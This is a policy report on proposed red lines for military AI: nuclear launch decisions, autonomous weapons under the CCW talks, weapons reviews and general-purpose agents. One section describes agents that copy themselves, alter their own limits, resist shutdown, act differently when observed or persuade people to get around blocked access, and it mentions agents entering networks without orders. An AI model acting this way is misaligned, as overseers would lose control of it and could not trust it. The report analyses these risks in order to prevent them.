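That list also requires approval for the uses that the bill bans elsewhere. The overlap is harmless as long as both parts stay in the bill. If negotiators removed the ban but kept the approval process, a senior official could authorise AI to select nuclear targets.

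Neither text had become law by the year's congressional elections in November. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked the annual defence bill in July over the war with Iran. Lawmakers were still seeking a negotiated final version after the elections, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*.

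The table shows how far the commitments and the two bills reach across the five functions.

| Function | Existing commitments that reach it | Effect of the 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 2022 statements, UN resolution | No ban; Gillibrand's approval process might apply |
| Assessment and advice | 2022 statements, UN resolution | Committee text bans AI only on a broad reading of "decision" |
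| Target planning | 2022 statements if planning counts as "informing"; UN resolution if planning software counts as NC3 | Gillibrand's bill bans AI target selection |
| The order | All of them, though section 1638 only assumes that the president decides | Committee text bans AI |
| Transmission and execution | 2022 statements, section 1638, UN resolution | Gillibrand's bill bans AI execution |

### An AI that shapes the warning

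Suppose a model reports a 97 per cent probability that missiles are on their way, but the warning is false. An officer passes the figure on, and the president, with perhaps ten minutes to decide, orders retaliation. The US–China sentence offers no clear ground for objection, because a human made the decision. Nor does section 1638, because people also carried out the order. The 2022 statements require human control and involvement in "informing" the president. The officer was involved, but whether anyone was in control depends on whether that officer had the means and time to examine the evidence behind the figure.

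Extending the red line to early warning would cover such a case, but it would also rule out AI that might make false warnings rarer.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 supports both sides of this argument. Sunlight reflected from clouds caused a satellite system to report several US missiles. A better classifier might have recognised the reflection. But the alarm went no further because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and thought that a real attack would involve more missiles.

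A made-up example shows how much a better classifier could help. Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 heat signals a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, while a real attack comes once a century. Over a century, the system raises 100 false alarms and one true one. If AI cuts the error rate by 90%, the system raises only ten false alarms, so there are ninety fewer occasions for a fatal mistake. Even so, ten of every eleven alarms are false. Officers who see a false alarm only once a decade may also trust the system more and be slower to doubt it when it is wrong.

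It is doubtful that a developer could demonstrate such an improvement. No one has recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to train and test a model on missile tests, space launches and simulations. Garcia warns that AI systems can produce unpredictable outputs in situations outside their training data, and that a system that performs well in controlled tests may fail when an opponent manipulates its inputs. An opponent planning a nuclear attack would have a strong incentive to manipulate them.

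AI could also remove an existing safeguard. US practice is to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects, because a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. If a single model interprets the data from both, an error in the model can corrupt both readings, so their agreement is no longer independent confirmation of an attack.

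The case for AI in early warning is therefore strongest when it works as an extra check, with operators keeping the original sensor data and a way to reach a conclusion without the model. A buyer can test this by switching the model off in an exercise and seeing whether the crew can still assess an attack in the time available. If they can't, the AI has taken over part of the decision, even if doctrine requires human control.

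### Whether rivals can check each other

One nuclear power could not easily confirm that another keeps AI out of its launch decision. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a command system runs, and engineers can install a different version after inspectors leave. An inspection thorough enough to find an automated launch function would also reveal how the command system works, which would be valuable information for an attacker. Garcia adds that states keep their military AI highly secret, and that this secrecy encourages rivals to assume the worst.

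Governments could still describe which steps require a person to act physically, how many people must act, and what happens when communications fail. They could also show visitors a launch centre where two officers have separate keys. This evidence would make a claim of human control more credible, but it would not prove that there is no other way to launch. The UN resolution calls for little more than this, and only "without prejudice to national security".

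Most nuclear powers have a reason to keep a promise to leave AI out of launch decisions even if nobody checks, since a leader gains little from a machine that can start a nuclear war by mistake. The exception is a state that fears a first strike will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system, because of that fear. Such a state would gain most from secretly automating retaliation, so its promise is the hardest to trust and the most important to verify.

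Checks within a country are easier than checks between countries. A ministry can demand the design documents, test the software and inspect the supplier's updates, while a foreign inspector probably could not do any of these. A government can therefore use procurement rules to find out whether its own forces are keeping its promise, though the rules cannot reassure an opponent.

### Three draft wordings

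The following drafts are suggestions for a ministry's purchasing rules, and no government has adopted them. The narrow version covers only the order and its execution:

> The ministry shall not buy or use an AI system that can order, launch or detonate a nuclear weapon without a separate, deliberate act by an authorised person.

This would forbid a fully automatic version of Perimeter, or software that turns a warning directly into a launch order. Engineers could check compliance by tracing every path from the software's output to a launch and confirming that each includes the human act. The ministry could still buy an AI warning system, a model that advises the head of government, or a tool that picks targets.

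The middle version keeps that sentence and adds two more:

> The ministry shall not buy or use AI to recommend the use of a nuclear weapon or to select its targets. It may use AI in early warning only if authorised staff can assess the same data without AI in the time available.

A ministry could then not buy a planning tool that assigns warheads, a model configured to advise on nuclear options, or a warning system that withholds the original data from its operators. General-purpose models would be harder to cover, because an officer can ask one for a nuclear recommendation even if the ministry bought it to summarise reports. The ministry would need to ban its staff from using the model this way, and the product would need a built-in restriction that testers had tried to bypass. The last sentence of the draft is technically a conditional permission, since it allows AI in a warning system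 that passes a test.

The wide version excludes AI from all five functions:

> The ministry shall not buy or use AI in any system that warns of or assesses a nuclear attack, plans the use of nuclear weapons, or transmits or executes a nuclear order.

The wide version would forbid everything above, along with AI that routes messages between command posts or detects intruders on nuclear networks. Gillibrand's bill expressly protects defensive cyber uses, rightly, because an undetected intruder could also cause a false warning. The definition of AI would be another problem. Her bill borrows one from existing US law that includes machine-based systems which make predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people, and this might cover warning software that is decades old. The ministry would also have to trace whether any intelligence reaching its nuclear staff had passed through a tool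 such as Maven. The wide version is the only one of the three that rules out an AI-generated false warning within the nuclear system itself, but it also rules out using AI to catch false warnings. The middle version is the better rule as long as crews can work without the model. If exercises show that they can't, the case for the wide version becomes much stronger.

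## Proposed limits on autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI agents

Limits on autonomous weapons and general-purpose models have met more resistance than the promise to keep software from launching nuclear weapons, because these limits affect products that militaries already use or plan to buy.

### What makes a red line workable

A red line is workable if the parties can define it, if someone can recognise a breach, and if each party is better off keeping it than living in a world without it. Experts used similar criteria at a closed meeting in London on 4 December 2025, part of the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 76 participants from 16 countries judged possible red lines by how clearly they were defined, how hard they were to measure and whether they were politically feasible.

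A rule is defined well enough if lawyers and engineers from rival countries would agree on whether it covers a given product. "No dangerous AI" fails this test, but "no weapon that fires when it senses a person" comes much closer to passing.

As with nuclear command, a limit that works in a procurement contract can fail in a treaty, because a rival state cannot inspect the software for breaches the way a buyer can.

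The cost test compares a world in which every state observes the red line with one in which none does. A state that gives up a useful weapon may still be better off if its rivals give it up too. If it can't tell whether they have, it must account for the risk that it is the only one complying.

### A ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest

Most proposals to limit autonomous weapons would ban those that nobody could use lawfully or keep under human control, and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Anews'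 *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to ban systems that target people or escape meaningful human control, and to restrict other autonomous systems.

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks air-defence radars by itself. Under the first tier, the army could not use the drone if nobody could predict what it would hit. The ICRC's proposal for this tier would also rule out the drone if it attacked people. A drone that passed would face limits on each mission. It might be allowed to attack only radars, no more than twice, within a ten-kilometre square and for thirty minutes, with an operator able to call it off.

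The case for the first tier starts with a warning in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This matters most when the target is a person, because the laws of war protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not run a serious risk of attacking these soldiers.

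Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, excludes targets whose status depends on how they are being used. An army may lawfully attack a bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the drone arrives.

### The text that states agreed in September 2026

States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), drafted "elements of an instrument", rules that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding document.

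The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what a detailed two-tier text looks like. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, and of any whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. States would refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law, apart from the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. For the remaining weapons, states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures that include:

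- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system can carry out autonomously;
- a safeguard that prevents the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the system in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

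The version the group adopted overnight on 4–5 September 2026 is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the laws of war rather than all international law. It still defines the weapons, requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war.

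At a preparatory meeting the following week, France named further gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, technical details of testing, and limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These losses matter for procurement because the deleted terms came closest to requirements a buyer could specify. An acceptance test can measure reliability under stated conditions, but it cannot directly measure compliance with the laws of war.

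The agreed definition covers what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained one of the definition's harder boundaries during the September session. If a crew selects a particular formation of tanks, people have chosen the "specific group of targets", and the weapon may fall outside the definition. If the crew sets only a category, such as any tank in the area, and the system decides which ones to attack, the weapon falls within the definition.

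Türkiye then stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. States can therefore agree on a definition and still disagree about their obligations under it.

### What the November 2026 Review Conference decided

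Support for binding rules grew before the conference. In August, 66 of the convention's 128 parties favoured negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and the number had reached 70 by September. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

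On the first day of the UN talks in Geneva, Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, and delegates had to meet informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. An all-night session ended on the morning of 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold works for a fund that promotes international law and wants a treaty, but other reports also describe Russia as the main obstacle.

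Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) notes that the expert group can still recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference created no new legal limit for a military buying an autonomous weapon in 2027.

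The major powers differ in how openly they resist binding rules. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, says that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding rules. The United States asked for several more years of work, with specialist subgroups and a voluntary exchange of national practice. Head Topics reports that it proposed a five-year timetable.

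India wanted the conference to endorse the September text and let the group keep deliberating, and it warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. China welcomed the text, supported further development of rules under the convention, and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept. That wording did not commit China to supporting or opposing a treaty. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

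### Which of these limits bear on catastrophe

Much of the CCW text protects individual civilians. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions matter even when one drone threatens one house, and they lower the risk of a catastrophe only indirectly. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, mentions a wider set of dangers, including escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors.

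Scale is the most obvious catastrophic factor, and the December draft addresses it by limiting the number of attacks. But the draft does not make clear whether the limit applies to each weapon or to the whole operation. Under a per-weapon limit of one, 10,000 drones could each attack once and all comply. To prevent mass killing, the limit has to apply to the swarm's total number of attacks.

The draft does less to address speed. It sets no minimum time for human review, and an off switch only helps if an operator notices the problem in time to prevent the damage.

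Interactions between swarms are even harder to limit. Two armies could each test their drones and keep within their own limits, yet the swarms' responses to each other could still escalate into a battle that neither commander ordered. Neither army can test against the other's actual software. One remedy would be a circuit breaker like those used by stock exchanges. A swarm that attacked more than a set number of times in ten minutes would stop until a person authorised it to continue. The drawback is that a real mass attack would also trigger the pause.

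A ban on anti-personnel weapons would protect surrendering soldiers and rule out the kind of swarm best suited to killing very large numbers of people. The September text lacks such a ban. It also applies only the laws of war, which do not govern a government's use of force against its own population in peacetime. That is one of the two cases in which Maas and colleagues took mass killing by swarm most seriously. The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit the development of these weapons "in all circumstances", so a police force could not acquire them from the army.

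### Applying the three tests to autonomous weapons

A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully requires states to give up almost nothing, because existing law forbids their use. That helps explain why Russia and the United States could accept it. Such a ban does poorly on the other two tests, because states disagree about what the law requires of an autonomous weapon, and wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. According to Anews, public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

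The anti-personnel ban is easier to define. The ICRC's proposal would cover any system triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The first criterion closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would not apply to a drone that targets trucks, even if it kills the driver, because its target profile is a truck. An engineer could check the profile with access to the software, which a rival would not have. A software update could also make the drone target people without changing its exterior.

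How much a state would lose militarily by accepting this ban depends heavily on its circumstances. In some drones used in the war in Ukraine, AI takes over only for the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). If the pilot has already picked the target, such a drone might fall outside the definition, which would make the ban easier to keep. But a country short of soldiers could still value drones that attack infantry by themselves. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* mentions that European states have been leaving the landmine ban because of Russian threats. Those states had accepted a ban on a similar weapon but decided that its military disadvantages had become too great.

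Limits on area, duration and number of attacks are easy to define once the numbers are set, but the draft does not set them. The ministry that owns the weapon can check compliance in its mission logs, though an opponent cannot. The limits make the weapon somewhat less effective, but commanders have their own reasons to want a drone that stops before it reaches friendly troops.

### Help with weapons of mass destruction

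Governments have no counterpart to the CCW text for general-purpose models. The Future Society had helped to launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and participants at the London meeting tried to make it more concrete. They identified seven domains, from child safety to military escalation. The Future Society cautions that the red lines listed in each domain had notable support but not full consensus.

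One proposed red line would forbid AI systems from giving malicious actors information or instructions that could help them develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Built-in safeguards would stop a model from producing the formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences needed to make them. A vaccine researcher may ask for the same protein sequence as a terrorist, so banning that content would block useful work. Allowing it only for legitimate purposes would depend on a guess about what the user intends. Participants wanted specialists to turn their knowledge into terms that developers could use in safety filters.

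Several participants preferred to rely on existing treaties and ask courts to apply them to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. This approach works well for chemical and biological weapons, which international conventions already prohibit. A military whose government has joined those conventions gives up almost nothing by keeping its AI from working on these weapons, as long as the rule allows research on vaccines and protective equipment.

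Nuclear weapons are different because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that have them. A red line against any help with nuclear weapons would stop a US laboratory from using a model to study how its warheads age. An exception for that laboratory would turn the red line into a conditional permission. The workable version forbids only helping any state or group to acquire nuclear weapons that it does not already have.

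Evaluators could check for a breach with an uplift study, which compares people working alone, people working with the AI system and the system working by itself. The Future Society's report proposes this method for manipulation, but it also suits weapons work if testers use harmless substitute tasks. The study measures how much the system helps, so someone still has to decide how much help counts as a breach.

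### Autonomous cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

The London participants treated large-scale cyberattacks and the autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws as unacceptable risks. Yet the cyber red lines they discussed covered models that communicate in hidden codes and unaudited models with access to sensitive data, rather than these risks. The closest they came to addressing them was a rule for infrastructure, under which an AI system may recommend actions but never execute them without human intervention.

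A military version might read, "No AI agent may attack a power, water or financial system unless an authorised person has ordered that attack." The rule would still permit ordered attacks, which may be lawful in war if the system is a military objective. It addresses agents that enter networks without orders, as happened in the civilian tests that became public in July 2026.

The term "power system" is clear enough, but "data centre" is less so, because one may serve a hospital, a bank and an air force at once. The main weakness is that breaches are hard to recognise, since the victim can't tell whether a person ordered the attack. The attacker's own ministry could find out from its logs if the agent couldn't alter them. The limit would restrict armed forces moderately. They would keep human-ordered attacks and automatic defence of their own networks, but give up agents that pick new targets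 faster than an operator can approve them.

### Agents that copy themselves, change their limits or resist shutdown

The same report discusses systems that copy themselves without permission, avoid shutdown or deceive the people who supervise them. To prevent such behaviour, participants suggested outright bans on models that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) while in use. They also wanted to deny advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services, which an agent could use to acquire resources.

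Two of these concerns also appear in the December CCW draft, which would require that an autonomous weapon be unable to significantly rewrite its own mission and that people be able to deactivate it in time. Diplomats and AI safety researchers started from different worries but arrived at similar engineering requirements.

The red line on copying is the easiest to define, because a model's weights either are or aren't on an unauthorised machine. A red line on agents changing their own limits is harder to define. An agent that edits its list of permitted targets clearly crosses it, but many systems adjust their settings as they run, and participants noted that any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary.

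Resistance to shutdown needs a careful definition in military use. A drone that has lost its radio link will not obey a stop command because it never receives one. If it had to shut down whenever it lost the link, an enemy could defeat it by jamming. A timer set before launch can solve this problem by letting the drone continue without contact but ending the mission after, say, twenty minutes. The red line then covers a system that disobeys a valid stop command it has received or alters its timer. It still allows the self-protection that Türkiye wanted to preserve, such as dodging an enemy missile.

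Testers can send a stop command and time the response. Passing this test is weaker evidence that a very capable model will obey in actual use, because some advanced systems have behaved differently when they knew they were being observed. Participants also warned that an agent might get around blocked access by finding a backdoor or persuading a person to act for it. Of the proposed red lines, those on agents would put a military at the least disadvantage, because no commander benefits from an agent that ignores commands. A military therefore has reason to insist on these red lines even if its rivals do not.

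### Why mass surveillance appears on suppliers' lists

Mass surveillance of US citizens is one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. Participants at the London meeting discussed a broader red line against using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression.

A company that sells general-purpose models has a particular reason to care about mass surveillance. Watching a whole population used to require enough analysts to read everything the state collected, but a language model can do that reading. The company's ordinary product already has this ability, since a model that summarises supply reports can summarise private messages. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, also needs sensors and hardware from other suppliers.

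Surveillance does not kill people directly, so it does not fit a definition of global catastrophe based on deaths, but it could contribute to one. A government that intended to kill part of its own population would first have to find those people, and it could use surveillance to identify targets for a swarm. More speculatively, it could use surveillance to silence people who might have stopped a reckless war. The main case for the red line rests on civil liberties, which should be enough reason for a buyer to accept it.

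A red line against mass surveillance is hard to apply. Lawyers could argue for years about whether searching a million phone records for one spy counts as mass surveillance. The work is also secret, and a supplier whose model runs on a classified network may never see what officials ask it. The usual argument that limits help rivals is weak here, because China gains little when the United States stops watching Americans. The drawback is that agencies would lose a tool for finding spies and terrorists.

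### Vague terms, fast defences and rivals who cheat

Critics object that phrases such as "meaningful human control" have no fixed content. Participants in London partly agreed, since testers would struggle to tell real oversight from rubber-stamping. But a ministry can replace the phrase with conditions such as how many recommendations an officer may handle in an hour, what evidence the screen must show, and what share of deliberately planted errors the officer must catch. The September definition also shows that states with opposed interests can agree on wording, although Türkiye's statement shows how much leeway they keep.

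Another objection is that some attacks arrive within seconds, so a ship may sink if a person must approve every shot at an incoming missile. The main proposals don't require this. The ICRC lists missiles as military objectives by nature, so an officer could switch the system on, set its zone and supervise it while it fires by itself. This answer is less satisfactory for crewed aircraft. Military aircraft are also lawful targets, but a mistake could kill a crew or passengers and start a war.

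The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer because it is sometimes right. The London participants reported that governments fear falling behind if they limit themselves, and expected governments to use national security as an excuse for superficial oversight. This fear is mostly misplaced for biological weapons and disobedient agents, because a rival that ignores the red line gains little that a sensible military would want. But a rival that ignored limits on anti-personnel drones could gain a real advantage. States that want a ban could conclude a treaty outside the CCW, which In den Bosch described in March as a risk if the talks failed. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably would not.

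Participants in London favoured smaller steps over a global treaty. One such step was writing red lines into procurement, which a government can do without waiting for Russia or the United States.

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence above. The table shows where the ability to recognise a breach depends on the observer.

| Candidate red line | Can the parties define it? | Can someone recognise a breach? | Does keeping it cost less than a world without it? |
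|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Partly: states disagree on what the law requires | Rarely: wreckage does not show who chose the target | Yes: the law already forbids their use |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Yes | Buyer: yes, by inspecting target profiles. Rival: no | Doubtful for states at war or under threat |
| Autonomous weapons used beyond set limits on targets, area, duration or number of attacks | Yes, once someone sets the numbers | Buyer: yes, from logs. Rival: no | Probably |
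| AI help with chemical or biological weapons | Partly: the same knowledge serves medicine | Partly: uplift studies need a threshold | Yes |
| AI help in acquiring new nuclear weapons | Partly: established nuclear states need an exclusion | Partly, as above | Yes for most states |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure that no person ordered | Partly: many systems have mixed uses | Attacker's ministry: yes, from secure logs. Victim: no | Probably |
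| Agents that copy themselves without permission | Yes | Partly: an agent may hide a copy | Yes |
| Agents that change their own limits | Partly: many systems adjust themselves | Partly: tests may miss it | Yes |
| Agents that disobey a valid shutdown command | Yes, if the rule allows for lost links | Mostly: testers can time the response, but a model may behave differently in a test | Yes |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Poorly | Poorly: the work is secret | Probably: rivals gain little, though agencies lose a tool |

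## Legal reviews and senior approval before a weapon is bought

Two existing procedures can stop a military from buying an autonomous weapon it should not have. One is the legal weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The other is a senior review that Directive 3000.09 adds in the United States, in which three high officials decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development and, later, service.

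### The legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

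The duty to review a weapon starts with research and continues until the weapon enters service. It covers acquisition, and a weapon only has to be new to the buyer, so a ministry that buys a drone another army has flown for years must still review it. The seller's legal opinion cannot replace the buyer's own review, because the two states may have joined different treaties.

A reviewer first checks whether a specific ban applies, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The reviewer then applies general rules, asking whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether its user can direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, because a state need not foresee every misuse. With a rifle, the soldier has to distinguish a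 tank crew from a farmer on a tractor. If an autonomous weapon takes over that task, the reviewer also has to ask whether the weapon can do it.

Each state chooses its own reviewers. Some rely on military lawyers, while others convene a committee that includes engineers and doctors. Perhaps twenty states are publicly known to review weapons systematically. The true number may be higher, since the protocol does not oblige a state to publish its results or describe its procedure. Ministries have reasons to keep reviews secret, because a review can reveal what a weapon does, where it fails and what the government's lawyers advised. As a result, outsiders rarely learn that a weapon was rejected, or why.

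### Which US weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive permits weapons subject to conditions, so it contains no red lines in the strict sense.

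Suppose a company now offers the radar-hunting drone to the Pentagon. Officials would have to settle four points.

1. Whether the directive applies. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers to the target. An armed drone that steers itself is covered.
2. Whether the weapon selects its own targets. If an operator picks an individual target or a "specific target group", the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. As in the Geneva text, a type of target is not a group, so a drone sent to attack any radar of a certain model is autonomous.
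3. Whether an exemption applies. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they attack only equipment and defend crewed vehicles, staffed bases or deployed uncrewed vehicles. For crewed vehicles and bases, the attack must also be too fast or too large for operators to handle shot by shot. Non-lethal jamming of equipment is exempt too. The radar drone is an offensive weapon, so none of this helps it.
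4. Whether an earlier approval already covers the drone. If not, it goes to senior review.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets alone, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one that the military *intends* to use only on targets an operator has selected. A service could therefore argue that a drone with dormant target-selection software is semi-autonomous. The definition that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 avoids this problem because it depends only on what the system can do. Under the directive, the service that wants the weapon makes and documents the initial classification. It can ask a working group of officials for advice, but it doesn't have to. Commanders need approval to switch the drone to an autonomous mode later.

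### What the three officials must verify

Before formal development, the weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive lists seven items for each decision. The table shows the main ones, which call for plans before development and evidence before fielding.

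| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in the environment, data and use |
| Testing | A plan covers realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
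| Correction | No separate item | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the development stage, officials also check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.

When the Pentagon develops a weapon and then fields it, the directive requires approval before each step. The first approval comes rather late to influence the design, because in most programmes development starts after engineers have completed a preliminary design review, when changing the basic architecture is expensive. A finished commercial product would presumably face only the review before fielding.

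The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association notes. The Senate committee's defence bill tries to supply one and would write the review process into law.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The services must still test the weapon and obtain a legal review, because those duties appear in other parts of the directive.

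### An overdue update and no public results

The Pentagon should already have replaced the 2023 text. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No new version appears to be public, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. If the Pentagon revises the text every year, a weapon could win approval for development under one standard and need approval for fielding under another.

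The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or waivers. Without a public tally, outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon, or how many weapons bypass it because of their classification.

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, which grew out of six tenets set out in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

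The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because officials who don't monitor a system can't know when it needs another review. The division that teaches the guidelines is also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February. The Arms Control Association also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for its operational test office, which the directive relies on to set the standards for realistic tests.

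### Targeting software that may not count as a weapon

Maven finds and ranks targets, but a person gives the strike order. If officials treat such software as part of a weapon system, it is semi-autonomous, because that class includes functions that point out targets to an operator. It then needs tests and a legal review but no senior approval. If they treat it as a separate, non-weapon product, the directive does not apply. Article 36 may still cover it, since a tool that changes how an army attacks could be a "means or method of warfare", but each state decides that for itself, usually in secret.

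CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs it. Its example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. Developers then added drone coordination, friend-or-foe identification, live video with AI analysis and secure messaging, one application at a time. A review of the original map would not have covered these later functions, and no single addition clearly turned Delta into a weapon.

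CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, including software that commands munitions. This would close a gap for systems that act alone, but it would not cover Maven, because a person still orders each strike. A senior review of tools like Maven would need a different criterion, such as how many recommendations an officer receives in an hour.

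The boundary may soon matter more. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If a software update to a product already in use changes that, there will be no new purchase contract that might prompt a review.

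### When a changed system needs a new review

Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. The change must also put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the wording of that approval matters a lot. Using a drone in a city requires a new review if officials approved it for "air-defence radars in desert terrain", but may not if they approved it for "military radars". Smaller changes still require testing to check that critical safety features work as before.

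Retraining is the hardest case because the product keeps its name and purpose while its weights change. In her Lieber Institute article, Allenhöfer calls for another weapons review, possibly with new tests and modifications, whenever a system's functions and qualities change "beyond a certain threshold". She does not say where the threshold lies, so a lawyer could demand a review after every update, while a programme manager could claim that no update needs one.

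A ministry could set the threshold with a fixed comparison. For example, it could keep 2,000 test images that the supplier has never seen and run every retrained version of the drone's software on them. If the new version classifies more than 20 images differently from the old one, a lawyer examines those cases. If even one protected object is reclassified as a target, the full review begins again. These figures are only illustrative, but both sides could apply a rule like this within a day.

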